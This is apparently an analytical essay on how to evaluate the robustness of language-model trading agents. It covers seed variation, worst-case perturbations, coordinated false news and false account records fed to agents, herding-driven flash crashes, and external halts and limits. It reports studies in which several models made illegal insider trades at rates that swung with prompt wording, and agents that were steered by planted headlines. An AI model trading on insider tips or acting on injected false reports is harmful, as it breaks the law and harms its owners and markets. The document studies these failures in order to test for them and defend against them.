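A tester therefore has to change the input as well as repeat it. Khatchadourian proposes tests with missing values and market shocks, which would partly do this, but the published results are projections from a small pilot, so they don't show how the agents would respond.

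Fixing the seed can also hide variation without removing it. For example, a model at temperature 0.7 might have a 60% chance of buying and a 40% chance of holding. With a fixed seed, it may buy in every replay of Monday's prompt, so the repeat baseline will be zero. On Tuesday the prices are different, so the same seed produces a different text and perhaps a different decision. Over 100 days with the same odds, the agent will still buy on about 60 and hold on about 40, much as it would with fresh seeds.

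That variation is useful because a firm that knows the model is nearly undecided can place a smaller order or none. A single fixed reply looks the same whether the model would buy 60% or 99% of the time. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that variation between replies is essential to how language models work. A firm can test its trading agent with many seeds to find the undecided cases, then fix the seed in live trading so that it can replay what happened.

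The same uncertainty exists at temperature 0, but it doesn't show in the output. If "buy" has a probability of 46.65% and "sell" 46.64%, an agent served deterministically will buy on every replay, even though the two probabilities are nearly equal. Moving the agent to a different chip could be enough to make it sell.

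## The view that the most harmful small change should set the limit

On the security view, a tester should judge an agent by the most harmful change within a permitted set, however well the agent handles the rest. A person who stands to gain from a bad trade can choose the change, and needs only one that works. Rounding differences on a busy server, by contrast, affect trades at random, so an agent's owner can reasonably ask how often that happens.

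Wang and Saxena give a second reason to distrust averages in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). Developers copy a few published designs that rely on the same models and news feeds, so a single change can reach many agents at once. An error that would cost one small account a few dollars can then move the market price. They also argue that accidents and attacks can't be assessed separately, because an attacker can create the shocks that a fragile agent handles badly.

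### Worst-case sensitivity

Let x be what the agent observes and C(x) the set of changed versions that the tester permits. Let h(x) be the expected harm when the agent reads x, such as the average loss or the probability of a forbidden trade. Then

average sensitivity = mean of h(x′) − h(x) over all x′ in C(x)

worst-case sensitivity = maximum of h(x′) − h(x) over all x′ in C(x)

Suppose an agent wrongly sells its holding in 5% of runs, and a tester tries 20 harmless-looking rewordings of its news feed. Nineteen have no effect and one raises the rate to 95%. The average rise is 4.5 percentage points, and the largest is 90. The average describes the owner's risk well if the wording varies by chance, but a hostile person who writes the text and knows which wording works can cause the full 90-point rise.

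Testers can underestimate or overestimate the worst case. They try only some of the permitted changes, so the true worst case may be worse than anything they find. But noise also inflates the highest of many measurements. If an agent buys half the time under each of 20 wordings and testers run each wording ten times, the highest measured rate will average about 79%, even though the wording has no effect. Testers can correct for this inflation by picking the worst wording from one batch of runs and measuring it again in a fresh batch.

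The result also depends on which changes the tester permits. A broad enough set always contains a disastrous one, because any sensible agent would sell after reading that a company had gone bankrupt. A high worst-case figure therefore counts against an agent only if a reasonable trader would have ignored every change in the set.

### Thirty-six versions of one dilemma

A test of insider trading shows how much the worst case can differ from the average. The testers used a scenario from Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in which a language model trades shares for a company in danger of bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about an unannounced merger, which the model can't legally use. The testers wrote 36 variants with different names, punctuation, formatting or phrasing, and gave each one to seven models 300 times at a temperature of 0.7.

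Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b never made the illegal trade. The other four models often did, at rates that depended heavily on the version. Three of them went from no violations under one version to between 70% and 88% under another. Llama 3.3 70B's highest and lowest rates were 88.7 percentage points apart. Changing only the employer's name moved its rate from 43.0% at "Meridian Partners" to 88.3% at "Phoenix Asset Management".

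These gaps are too large to be due to chance. With 300 runs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so the rates of 36 variants with no real effect would typically span about 12 points.

Some variants were not strictly harmless, however. One full rewrite changed a 7% loss on the stock to 8% and gave the next day as the date of the announcement, which might reasonably make a trader act sooner. The employer names are cleaner evidence because a company's name doesn't affect whether a trade is legal.

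The four models also broke the law more often under the published wording than on average across the variants. A tester who used only that wording would have overestimated the average and missed the extremes. The three models that always refused had no spread, but the test covered a single dilemma, so their behavior may vary on others.

### Invented news and false records

Invented news is a much larger change than a new company name. In *TradeTrap* (December 2025), Yan and colleagues tested its effect on two language-model agents. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index through October, without fees. The adaptive agent chose its own tools and steps, while the procedural agent always analysed, decided and traded in the same order. The researchers replaced some news and social-media posts with coordinated false stories but left the prices unchanged.

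| Agent and news | Return | Maximum drawdown | Largest holding, average share of account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, no added news | 7.81% | 2.33% | 26% |
| Adaptive, true news | 11.59% | 4.67% | 43% |
| Adaptive, false news | 5.26% | 4.92% | 41% |
| Procedural, false news | 5.83% | 0.99% | 13% |

Yan and colleagues found that the adaptive agent earned 6.3 percentage points less with false news than with true news. But they report no repeated runs, seeds or model names, so the gap could partly be due to variation between runs. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, changing only the seed moved returns by 5.2 points on average, though over a different period.

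The comparison for the procedural agent is weaker still. Yan and colleagues conclude that false news left its return close to the undisturbed level, but they give no result for this agent with true news. Elsewhere in the study, they report its undisturbed return as 0.91% or 0.99%. Its return with false news was almost five points higher, which is more likely due to chance or a difference in set-up than to a benefit of false news.

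The largest loss came from a false account record. At every step, the record showed the procedural agent still holding certain shares, so it kept selling them, built up a large short position (a bet that the price will fall) and lost 61% of its money. The adaptive agent received the opposite error and kept buying a stock that it appeared not to own. It earned 9.83%, more than it earned undisturbed, because the market rose that month. Judged by returns alone, the second error would look harmless, even though it led the agent to take more risk.

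Yan and colleagues' simulator kept a correct record of both accounts throughout. A program that checked each order against that record and enforced a fixed limit on position size could have stopped both agents without querying a model.

### When one change reaches many agents

An effect too small to matter to one owner can be large when many agents share it. Suppose 10,000 agents each sell with probability 5%. About 500 will sell, give or take 22. If a shared change raises the probability to 6%, about 100 more will sell, which is far outside the normal variation. A tester working with a single agent would need more than 8,000 runs with the change, and as many without it, to detect that rise reliably.

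Wang and Saxena studied a far stronger effect. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 108 market situations each, running each situation three times at a temperature of 0.7. In each situation, the model owned 300 shares and could buy, sell or hold. Half the situations included one unsourced report that regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold in 77% of cases, nearly always the whole position. Without it, Luna never traded, and the other two sometimes sold after a price fall when they were already losing money. An accounting investigation would be serious if it were real, so selling isn't absurd, but a careful trader would want to know who had reported it.

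A smaller change also had a large effect on Gemini. Wang and Saxena replayed a hoax that hackers had posted from a news agency's account in 2013. When the text named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of decisions, and in most of its other replies it identified the old hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", Gemini sold in 96% of decisions. An average over the two versions would not show that Gemini's caution depended on recognising the text.

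Luna was more careful with this hoax and another about an explosion. It held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions, and nearly all of those replies said the report needed confirmation.

### From one headline to a crash

The researchers then put hundreds of agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market, as part of a framework they call FARSIGHT. A share is always worth $100, and value traders buy whenever its price is lower. For each dollar of underpricing, they buy 80 shares per second. The price therefore tends to fall until their purchases match the sales:

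fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

If a seller spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes, the rate is 200 shares per second and the expected fall is $2.50. The simulation gave a fall of 2.6%. Suppose instead that 400 agents each hold 300 shares and make a decision every four minutes. The headline reaches 14 in every 15 agents, so they sell about 112,000 shares within one four-minute cycle. That is 467 shares per second, for an expected fall of about $5.80. The price falls further than with the single seller, even though the agents sell fewer shares, because they sell them faster.

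The simulated fall was even deeper, averaging about 9.6%. This is probably because orders arrive in random clumps, and each order moves the price further when the market is already volatile. When Wang and Saxena removed the second effect, the share of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents that crashed dropped from 93% to zero.

The researchers count a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. With 100 DeepSeek agents, one headline caused a crash in 2% of runs. The rate rose to 30% with 150 agents and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever of the three models the agents used. The agents' behavior came from a table of earlier answers, so the researchers ran a check in which Luna generated a new decision for each agent after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five with 400, exactly as it had with the table.

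The agents could also worsen a price fall that they had not started, but this depended on the model. Without agents, a large outside seller lowered the price by 9.2%. Adding 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 17.3%, because they sold as the price dropped. With Gemini it reached only 10.8%, and with Luna it stayed at 9.2%. The study's summary refers to agents that "nearly double" such a crash, but only the DeepSeek agents did so. When they made decisions every minute instead of every four minutes, the fall reached 35.9%.

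### Halts and hard limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading agents, seven of which had publicly released code. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and none of the released programs enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. The researchers added such controls to their simulation. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

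| Control | False headline | Moderate outside selling | Heavy outside selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second news source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The automatic halt freezes the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They use the broker's prices, so an agent that believes a false story still can't bypass them.

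Each control fails when its trigger comes too late or doesn't apply. The hard limits were less effective against the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything, and the market still crashed in 6% of those runs. Requiring a second source prevented the headline crash but did nothing when falling prices triggered the sales. This requirement also depends on the second source being independent. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of headline runs.

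A hard limit also has to halt the agent's trading while leaving its holdings unsold. Wang and Saxena tried a conventional stop-loss, which sells automatically after a 3% loss, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each forced sale lowered the price and pushed other agents past their own limits.

The trading pause that American exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 headline runs. It starts when a price stays at the edge of a band around the stock's average price over the past five minutes. The agents' orders arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

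To test the objection that halts could trap investors in a stock after genuine bad news, the researchers lowered the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. One drawback is that the agents' own trading sometimes triggers halts in quiet markets. In a calm hour, 400 Gemini agents set off an average of 2.4 halts, and 400 DeepSeek agents set off an average of 0.6.

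Recovery may be easier in the simulation than in practice, because the simulated value traders always know what the share is worth and keep buying. In a real crash, such buyers may wait. The simulation also gives every agent the controls, so it doesn't show how much one owner would gain by adopting them alone.

### Whether variety spreads the orders

Agents that respond identically send their orders at the same time, while differences between agents can spread the orders out. If so, an agent that always gives the same answer to the same input could satisfy its auditor and still make the market more fragile once thousands of people run copies of it.

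Differences in timing between agents make crashes less likely, but only up to a point. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline crashed the market in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. With 600 agents, it still crashed the market in 97% of runs. The average cycle also rose from four minutes to five and a half, so some of the improvement probably came from slower trading rather than varied timing.

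Using different models hardly helped against the headline, since all three tended to sell. With 200 agents split among the three, the market still crashed in 92% of runs. Giving the agents five different investment styles worked better. With 200 DeepSeek agents, crashes fell to 4% of headline runs, although all runs with 400 agents still crashed. However, Luna agents told to follow trends sold because of a price fall alone, which Luna had never done before, and a mixed group of 400 deepened the heavy outside sell-off from 9.2% to 12.7%.

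Random sampling provides less variety than it seems to. Barton and colleagues report that 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts on their memecoin platform bought the same token within one hour on 1 March 2026, with a peak of 441 purchases in a minute. Every agent used the same model at a temperature of 0.6. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (T.J., 2026), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, reports that the accounts' owners chose the settings and wrote strategies, but only the agents could choose ordinary trades. Neither the owners' different instructions nor the random sampling prevented the rush.

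If each agent had independently had a 44.7% chance of buying in that hour, two runs of the same agent would have disagreed about 49% of the time, but the total number of buyers would almost always have been between 1,490 and 1,600. Random draws would have changed which agents bought, with little effect on how many did.

The rush was far above the platform's normal activity. The fleet made about 300,000 transactions in 21 days. If half were purchases spread evenly over 12 tokens, each token averaged about 25 purchases an hour. The rush doesn't prove the shared model was responsible, because a sharp price rise might have attracted many different models too, and no second fleet was running for comparison. Barton and colleagues also found that the average overlap between two accounts' holdings rose from 30% to 47% over the 21 days. But the platform periodically eliminated its weakest token, and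 accounts with fewer tokens to choose from will overlap more by chance.

Mixing models can also make a market less predictable without making it safer. *Machine Spirits* first tested markets in which all six price forecasters used the same model. It counted a bubble when the price stayed above five times the asset's fundamental value for at least three rounds. For 14 of 15 models, either every run produced a bubble or none did, even though the forecasters sampled at a temperature of 1 and usually made different forecasts. The exception, Qwen3-32B, produced bubbles in 40% of its runs.

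They then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times, changing only the random seed. When each model traded in its own market, two always produced bubbles and four never did, for an average rate of 33%. The mixed market produced bubbles in 52% of runs. In some runs, prices were calm for the first half and a bubble formed later.

Some models behaved differently when placed with different models. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast the fundamental value among copies of itself. When it was placed with five Qwen3-14B forecasters, which tend to follow trends, it began to predict what they would do and followed the trend too. It earned more than they did, and the bubbles became sharper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, and it dampened the swings. A tester who examined only markets of identical models would have rated both models as stabilising.

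These markets had only six participants, who submitted forecasts and didn't trade directly. Still, the results make it hard to argue that variety always makes a market safer. The mixed market was safer than one made up entirely of models that produce bubbles, but much more dangerous than one made up of models that forecast the fundamental value.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a mathematical reason why adding more agents may not remove their shared errors. They separate each agent's trade into the part that responds to mispricing and the part that remains. If the remaining parts have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, the variance of their average over N agents is

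(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the fixed term at 0.010 from seven models' answers to 64 market situations. Averaging ten such models would therefore reduce the variance only to about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. The correlation between single decisions is probably lower, because the researchers averaged five answers from each model for each situation before comparing models, which removed much of the random variation within each model.

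Agreement among traders can help a market when it is based on good information. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model. Prices moved closer to the asset's true value with each of the three models they tried.

The effect reversed when every agent read the same misleading commentary in every round, which claimed that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. If the true value was $120, the agents would conclude that it was about $92 to $96, so a share priced at $100 looked expensive and they sold. In markets made up entirely of language-model agents, prices were five to seven times further from the true value than with random traders alone. The commentary was a large change, and each condition had only three seeds, but the errors came from the same model-driven agreement that had kept prices accurate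 before.

Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies wouldn't solve the problem, because pairs of more capable models behaved more alike and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The evidence is thin. They list eight models, two from each of four companies, but compare only seven, so just three of the 21 pairs share a provider. Each model also appears in several pairs, so the pairs aren't independent observations. And because each simulated market contained only one language model, the study didn't test whether a mixture would have done better.

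## Whether a changed action is an error

Even a threshold rule that is exactly right will sometimes trade differently when its input is slightly wrong. When a small perturbation changes a trade, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the agent has no strategy, while Barton and colleagues find fault only if the results get worse. The threshold rule shows why neither view fits every case.

### How often a sound rule flips

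Let s be a stock's expected return for the next day, on a scale where it varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. The agent buys when s is above a threshold θ and otherwise stays in cash. But the agent sees s plus some noise, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ. If the true signal is a distance d from the threshold, the noise changes the action only when it exceeds d in the direction of the threshold:

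P(flip at distance d) = Φ(−d/σ)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The chance of a flip is 50% at the threshold, 16% at a distance of σ, 2.3% at 2σ and about 0.1% at 3σ.

The average share of flips also depends on how often the signal comes close to the threshold. If σ is small, the signal's density f is nearly constant across the narrow zone where flips occur. Adding up both sides of the threshold gives

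average share of flips ≈ f(θ) × 2σ × ∫₀^∞ Φ(−u) du ≈ 0.8 × f(θ) × σ

because the integral is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. A standard normal signal has a density of 0.4 at zero. With the threshold there, noise of 0.05 flips about 1.6% of decisions. For noise of 0.5 the approximation gives 16%, and the exact share, arctan(σ)/π, is 15%.

These figures compare a noisy run with a noise-free one. Two runs that each have their own noise disagree more often, on 2.2% of decisions in the quieter case and 20% in the noisier one. Buying when the noisy signal is above zero is still the best way to use it, but a tester who required perfect agreement would reject that rule.

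### Where the flips fall

Suppose a purchase earns s on average and cash earns nothing, so the right threshold is zero. A flip at distance d from the threshold then loses d, and flips are most common where d is small. The average loss is about f(θ) × σ²/2, so the loss grows with the square of the noise, while the number of flips grows in proportion to the noise. Noise of 0.05 reduces the rule's expected profit by about 0.12%. Noise of 0.5 causes about nine times as many flips but reduces the profit by 10.6%, or 85 times as much.

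An agent that flipped the same share of decisions, 1.6%, at random, regardless of how clear the signal was, would lose 3.2% of the profit. That is about 25 times the loss from noise of 0.05, even though both agents would agree with the noise-free rule equally often.

Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* proves a more general result for agents that choose between two actions. The action gap is the difference in value between the two, and an error in the agent's value estimates can change its choice only if the error is at least half the gap. If the share of situations with a gap below t is at most c × t^ζ, where c and ζ are constants, then the loss is at most a constant times error^(1+ζ). When ζ = 1, this bound is proportional to the square of the error, as in the threshold example. In a simulated walk along a chain of 500 positions, the exponent was about 1.85, so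 reducing the error tenfold reduced the loss about 70-fold.

Similar evidence comes from database search, where software estimates how many records meet a condition and uses that estimate to choose a search method. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Filtered ANN as a Phase Transition*, found that estimation errors did about 290 times more damage near the point where the best method changes than elsewhere. They concede that this is partly true by definition for any software that chooses by a threshold.

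More surprisingly, when the software's switching point was 20% to 40% off, it kept choosing badly near that point even with perfect estimates. A trading agent can have the same fault. If the right threshold is zero, a noise-free agent that buys only above 0.5 never flips a decision but gives up about 12% of the profit. It does worse than the agent with noise of 0.5, which flips 15% of its decisions.

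### Separate thresholds for buying and selling

A designer can reduce flips by using one threshold for buying and a lower one for selling. For example, the agent might buy when the signal reaches 0.10, sell when it falls to −0.10 and keep its position in between. Suppose the agent owns the stock, the signal is 0.02 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. Noise would make the agent sell 34% of the time with a single threshold at zero, but only 0.8% of the time with separate thresholds.

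The drawback of separate thresholds is that they delay trades. If the signal climbs by 0.02 a day from −0.30, it reaches zero on day 15 and 0.10 on day 20, so the agent buys five days late and misses a total expected return of 0.20 on the signal's scale. Separate thresholds can also make a disagreement between runs last longer. When the signal is exactly 0.10, an agent in cash buys in half of its runs. If the signal then drops back to zero, the runs that bought keep the stock and the others stay in cash.

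The best distance between the thresholds depends on trading costs. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues, 2012) studies a trader who pays a cost Γ per share and has a limit on position size. The best strategy is to take the maximum long position once the signal reaches q*, take the maximum short position once it reaches −q*, and otherwise leave the position unchanged.

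It may seem sensible to trade as soon as the total gain expected from the signal exceeds the cost. But the signal may reverse before the gain arrives, and the trader would then pay to switch back. Waiting until the next step's gain alone covers the cost is usually too cautious, because a signal that persists will keep paying. When the signal lasts for many steps and is fairly strong compared with the costs, the best threshold is

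q* ≈ (3Γβ²/2)^(1/3)

where β is the typical random change in the signal per step. A cost eight times higher therefore only doubles the threshold. If Γ is $1, β is $0.001 and the signal fades by 0.1% per step, q* is more than ten times the threshold at which the total expected gain covers the cost.

Zhang and colleagues say that language models lack this kind of tolerance. A developer could add it by asking the model for a numerical forecast and having ordinary software apply the two thresholds. The thresholds still have to suit the signal. *Performance-Driven Causal Signal Engineering for Financial Markets under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns against setting them near the signal's median size, because the signal would exceed that size half the time and cause frequent trades.

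### Failing to react

If the thresholds were far enough apart, the agent would almost never flip, but it would also miss most of its useful trades. Barton and colleagues found a clear case of agents failing to react. They sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by the asset's typical hourly price move during the day before the trade. Multiplying that move by the leverage gives the typical hourly gain or loss on the money backing the position.

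| Volatility group | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Move × leverage | Positions liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5.0 | 1.5% | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0 | 2.5% | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0 | 3.5% | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0 | 4.7% | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0 | 6.1% | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (most volatile) | 1.75% | 5.0 | 8.8% | 4.3% | −0.98% |

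Leverage in the most volatile group would have had to be about 0.9 to keep risk at the calmest group's level. Returns fell as volatility rose, even excluding liquidated positions, which the platform closes by force because their losses have used up most of the money behind them. Poor entry timing doesn't seem to explain the lower returns, because entries did about equally well in every group under a fixed exit rule.

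A tester who changed only the volatility would probably see the same leverage every time and might call these agents stable. Their lack of response to volatility may come partly from their instructions. Each step up on the owner's risk setting raised leverage by about 0.4, and when owners named a figure in their written strategy, the agents followed it closely. But when a test required agents to state how far the price was from liquidation before opening a position, they did so only 45% of the time, and the requirement didn't change the sizes they chose.

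Positive controls can catch this fault before an agent trades. *LiveTradeBench* tests for it in live trading records by applying each decision several days late. The delay made results worse, but it should have made no consistent difference if the decisions were unrelated to current conditions. This is evidence that the agents responded to something timely, though the test doesn't identify what.

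An agent can also react to the wrong thing. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a language-model agent received no market data. It still traded when it could see the stocks' real names, presumably because it remembered them from training. When the names were hidden, it stayed in cash, which is sensible for an agent with no information.

### Three kinds of changed action

A changed action can reflect a near-tie between options, a switch to an equally good alternative, or an arbitrary reversal. A tester can usually tell these apart with three measurements.

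| | Distance from the threshold | Action probabilities | Estimated value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie | Within about 2σ | Change gradually with the signal | Small |
| Equally good alternative | Any distance | Divided among actions that fit the same instruction | About zero, including fees |
| Arbitrary reversal | Usually more than 3σ | Jump after a harmless change, or stay close when one action is clearly better | Often large |

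Suppose an agent is instructed to sell when an indicator reaches 70, and the indicator's noise is 0.5. If the agent sells at 69.8 in some runs but not others, the decision is a near-tie, because 69.8 is within the noise of the threshold. If an agent is instructed to buy a rising coin and two coins have the same prospects, both choices are equally good. But if the agent with the sell rule never sells at 40 under the original prompt and does so in 90% of runs after a rewording that keeps the meaning, the reversal is arbitrary.

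A language model may have no written threshold, but a tester can look for one in a frozen replay by raising the indicator in small steps and recording how often the agent sells at each step. The threshold is the indicator value at which the agent sells 50% of the time, and the distance between the values at which it sells 16% and 84% of the time is about 2σ. If the selling rate rises and falls erratically, the agent has no stable threshold for that indicator.

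Probabilities alone can mislead because a model may assign similar probabilities to two actions of very different value. The estimate of value lost helps identify these cases and also shows when a threshold is in the wrong place.

Whether two actions are equally good depends on what happens after the next step. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, wanted software to offer doctors every treatment whose value is within a set margin of the best. They point out that an action may look close to the best only if every later choice is assumed to be perfect, so their method assumes the worst permitted choice at each later step. In trading, a choice that costs 0.1% of the account hardly matters once, but making it on 250 days in a row lowers the account by 22%. Fees matter too. If two coins have equal prospects and the agent already owns one, keeping it is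 better than paying to switch.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* found that a game-playing agent's preferred action changed in about 5% of situations after each training update, even when its scores had stopped changing. It argues that these changes can help an agent explore during training, but *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats them as a source of bias in learning and tries to reduce them. Neither paper shows that similar changes would be harmless in a finished trading agent.

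Value lost is the hardest of the three to measure in a real market, because a tester sees only the result of the action taken. Even when the tester can calculate what the other action would have earned, daily returns are very noisy. Suppose one action earns 0.05% a day more on average, but the daily difference has a standard deviation of 2%. Detecting that advantage with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm would take about 12,500 trading days, or 50 years.

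### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To settle the dispute, researchers would need an agent with demonstrated skill, many repeats of each decision and a reliable estimate of the value of every alternative. Barton and colleagues repeated each decision many times, but their models showed no skill.

A simulated market can provide the value of each action. In *CrashGym*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between two ways to limit a coming crash: make an indebted trader sell half its position, or keep a standing offer to buy. In some conditions, the models could first run experiments on a copy of the market. The simulator then ran both options eight times, using the same random draws for each option, so the loss from a wrong choice could be calculated exactly for those eight repeats.

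GPT-5.6 Luna chose the better option in 30 of 48 cases without experiments. It did so in 37 cases with one version of the experimental market and in 44 with another. A coin toss would be right in about 24, so at least the best result shows skill at this task.

The study also shows that an agent can make fewer errors and still lose more. In an earlier exploratory round, GPT-5.6 Sol made six mistakes in one version of the experimental market and two in the other. Its average loss was higher in the version with two mistakes, at 1.09 units against 0.76, because each mistake there lost about 26 units, compared with about six in the other version.

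Lu and colleagues asked for each decision once, at temperature 0, so they did not test whether the models would repeat their choices. A follow-up could run each of the 48 decisions 20 times unchanged and 20 times with harmless perturbations, at the temperature used in live trading. That would take 1,920 runs, and the researchers would score each changed action by the value it lost.

If most flips occur between options of nearly equal value, they should become rarer as the difference in value grows, and the total loss from them should be a small part of what was at stake. This would support Barton and colleagues. If the agent flips just as often when one option is far better, Zhang and colleagues would be right that it lacks a coherent policy, even if its average results are good.

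The choice in *CrashGym* happens only once, whereas a trading agent's earlier purchases continue to affect it. A trading version would therefore need to give the agent an account, charge fees and run each alternative forward for several days before scoring it.

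## How to decide what level of sensitivity is acceptable

An agent's owner usually has to decide whether to use it before researchers have settled that dispute. The owner can decide without choosing one of the five views, because a tester can measure something for each: the growth of a gap between runs, the share of changed actions, the money lost, the success of replays and the effect of the most harmful small change. The owner has to set limits for these measurements before seeing any results.

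Limits chosen after the test are easy to adjust to fit the result. Barton and colleagues warn that when one of 35 nested definitions gives a result above zero, this "is what chance looks like". If 35 definitions were independent, at least one would pass a 5% test by luck 83% of the time. Nested definitions overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The tester should also fix the number of days in advance. One of Barton and colleagues' own p-values moved from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277, so the conclusion depended on when they looked.

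### Which actions may change

The tester first sorts the test cases by whether the agent's action must stay the same, may change or must change. The class depends on both the situation and the perturbation. An example is the earlier agent that must sell when an indicator reaches 70, with noise of 0.5 in the indicator.

| The action | Example | What counts against the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Must not change | The indicator is at 60, and the tester rewords the prompt without changing its meaning | Any change beyond the repeat baseline |
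| May change | The indicator is at 69.8, and the tester rounds it to 70 | Only the money lost |
| Must change | The tester raises the indicator from 60 to 75 | Any failure to sell |

If two people who know the strategy can't agree on how to classify a case, it belongs in the middle class, where the action may change. The tester should report how many cases are in this class, because an agent will look steady if the tester excuses most of its changes. Zhang and colleagues would disagree most with Barton and colleagues about this class, so the owner has to decide how large it can be.

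### Setting four limits

**Excess disagreement.** The owner can derive this limit from the loss they are willing to accept:

allowed excess = yearly loss budget / (decisions per year × average loss per changed action)

Suppose the owner accepts losing 0.5% of the account a year. The agent makes 250 decisions a year, and each changed action costs 0.04% of the account on average, including fees. The allowed excess is then 0.5% / (250 × 0.04%) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. An agent that decides every four hours makes 2,190 decisions a year, so the same annual loss allows only about 0.6 points. The average loss per changed action is hard to estimate in a real market, but fees give a rough minimum when the changes lead to extra trades.

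An average position gap can hide how much risk the differences create. Suppose a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 2%. If two runs' holdings always differ by 0.05, their returns over 250 days will typically differ by about 1.6 percentage points. If the holdings are identical on 95% of days and differ by 1 on the other 5%, the average gap is still 0.05, but the returns will typically differ by about 7 points. The owner should therefore also limit how large a gap may become and how long it may last.

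**Added loss in the worst runs** is the average loss in the worst 5% of perturbed runs minus the average loss in the worst 5% of clean runs. It needs its own limit because a few events can cause most of the losses, and the owner would learn almost nothing about that risk from a typical position. Of the 6,400 closed positions that Barton and colleagues examined, the platform forcibly closed only 205, or 3.2%, but these accounted for 74% of gross losses.

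The owner might require that, after a single early perturbation, the gap between the perturbed and unperturbed positions close within 20 trading days in 95% of runs. The tester should also check whether gaps of different sizes grow at the same percentage rate, which would suggest exponential growth. A small average gap over a short test doesn't rule out exponential growth, because the gap may still have been growing when the test ended.

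These limits should apply to each perturbation separately, so that an average can't hide one harmful rewording.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A standard significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that the perturbation has no effect. A short or noisy test may produce little such evidence even when the effect is large. For example, if a perturbation adds 8 points of disagreement but the test is so short that the standard error is 5 points, the difference will not be significant 64% of the time. A careless tester could therefore make an agent look stable by running fewer days.

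An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the effect is too large, and the agent passes only if the data show otherwise. If e is the true excess and m the allowed excess, the tester tries to reject two claims:

e ≥ m and e ≤ −m

Each test has a 5% risk of error. The agent passes both if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% on one side.

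With a limit of 5 points, no agent could pass a test with a standard error of 5 points. The test's 90% interval would be about 16 points wide, too wide to fit within the permitted range of −5 to 5.

The lower limit matters because a perturbation can make an agent more consistent while changing what it usually does. Some of these changes leave the excess at zero, so the tester also needs to compare the action probabilities directly.

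Requiring an agent to pass under every perturbation makes it harder to approve a good agent, though it doesn't raise the risk of approving a bad one. If a good agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it will pass all of them only 12% of the time. The tester therefore needs more data for each perturbation.

### An agent that passes one limit and breaks another

Suppose the owner allows an excess of 5 points and an added drawdown of 3 points in the worst 5% of runs. The tester replays 120 trading days with and without a harmless rewording. The excess averages 3 points and varies between days with a standard deviation of 12. If the days are independent, the standard error is 12 / √120 ≈ 1.1, and the 90% interval is

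3 ± 1.645 × 1.1 = 1.2 to 4.8

The interval lies within the limit, so the agent passes. The interval also lies entirely above zero, so the rewording almost certainly has some effect. The agent would therefore have failed a significance test, even though the effect is small enough for the owner to accept.

The margin is narrow. A 95% interval would run from 0.9 to 5.1 and cross the limit, which is one more reason to choose the rule beforehand. If the true excess is 3 points, the agent will pass a test of this length only about 57% of the time. Raising the pass rate to 80% would take about 220 days. If the rewording had no effect, 50 days would be enough.

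The tester then runs the whole trading loop 200 times with each wording, from many starting dates. The maximum drawdown averages 12% in the worst ten clean runs and 19% in the worst ten perturbed runs. The added drawdown is 7 points, more than twice the limit, so the owner should reject the agent even though its actions passed.

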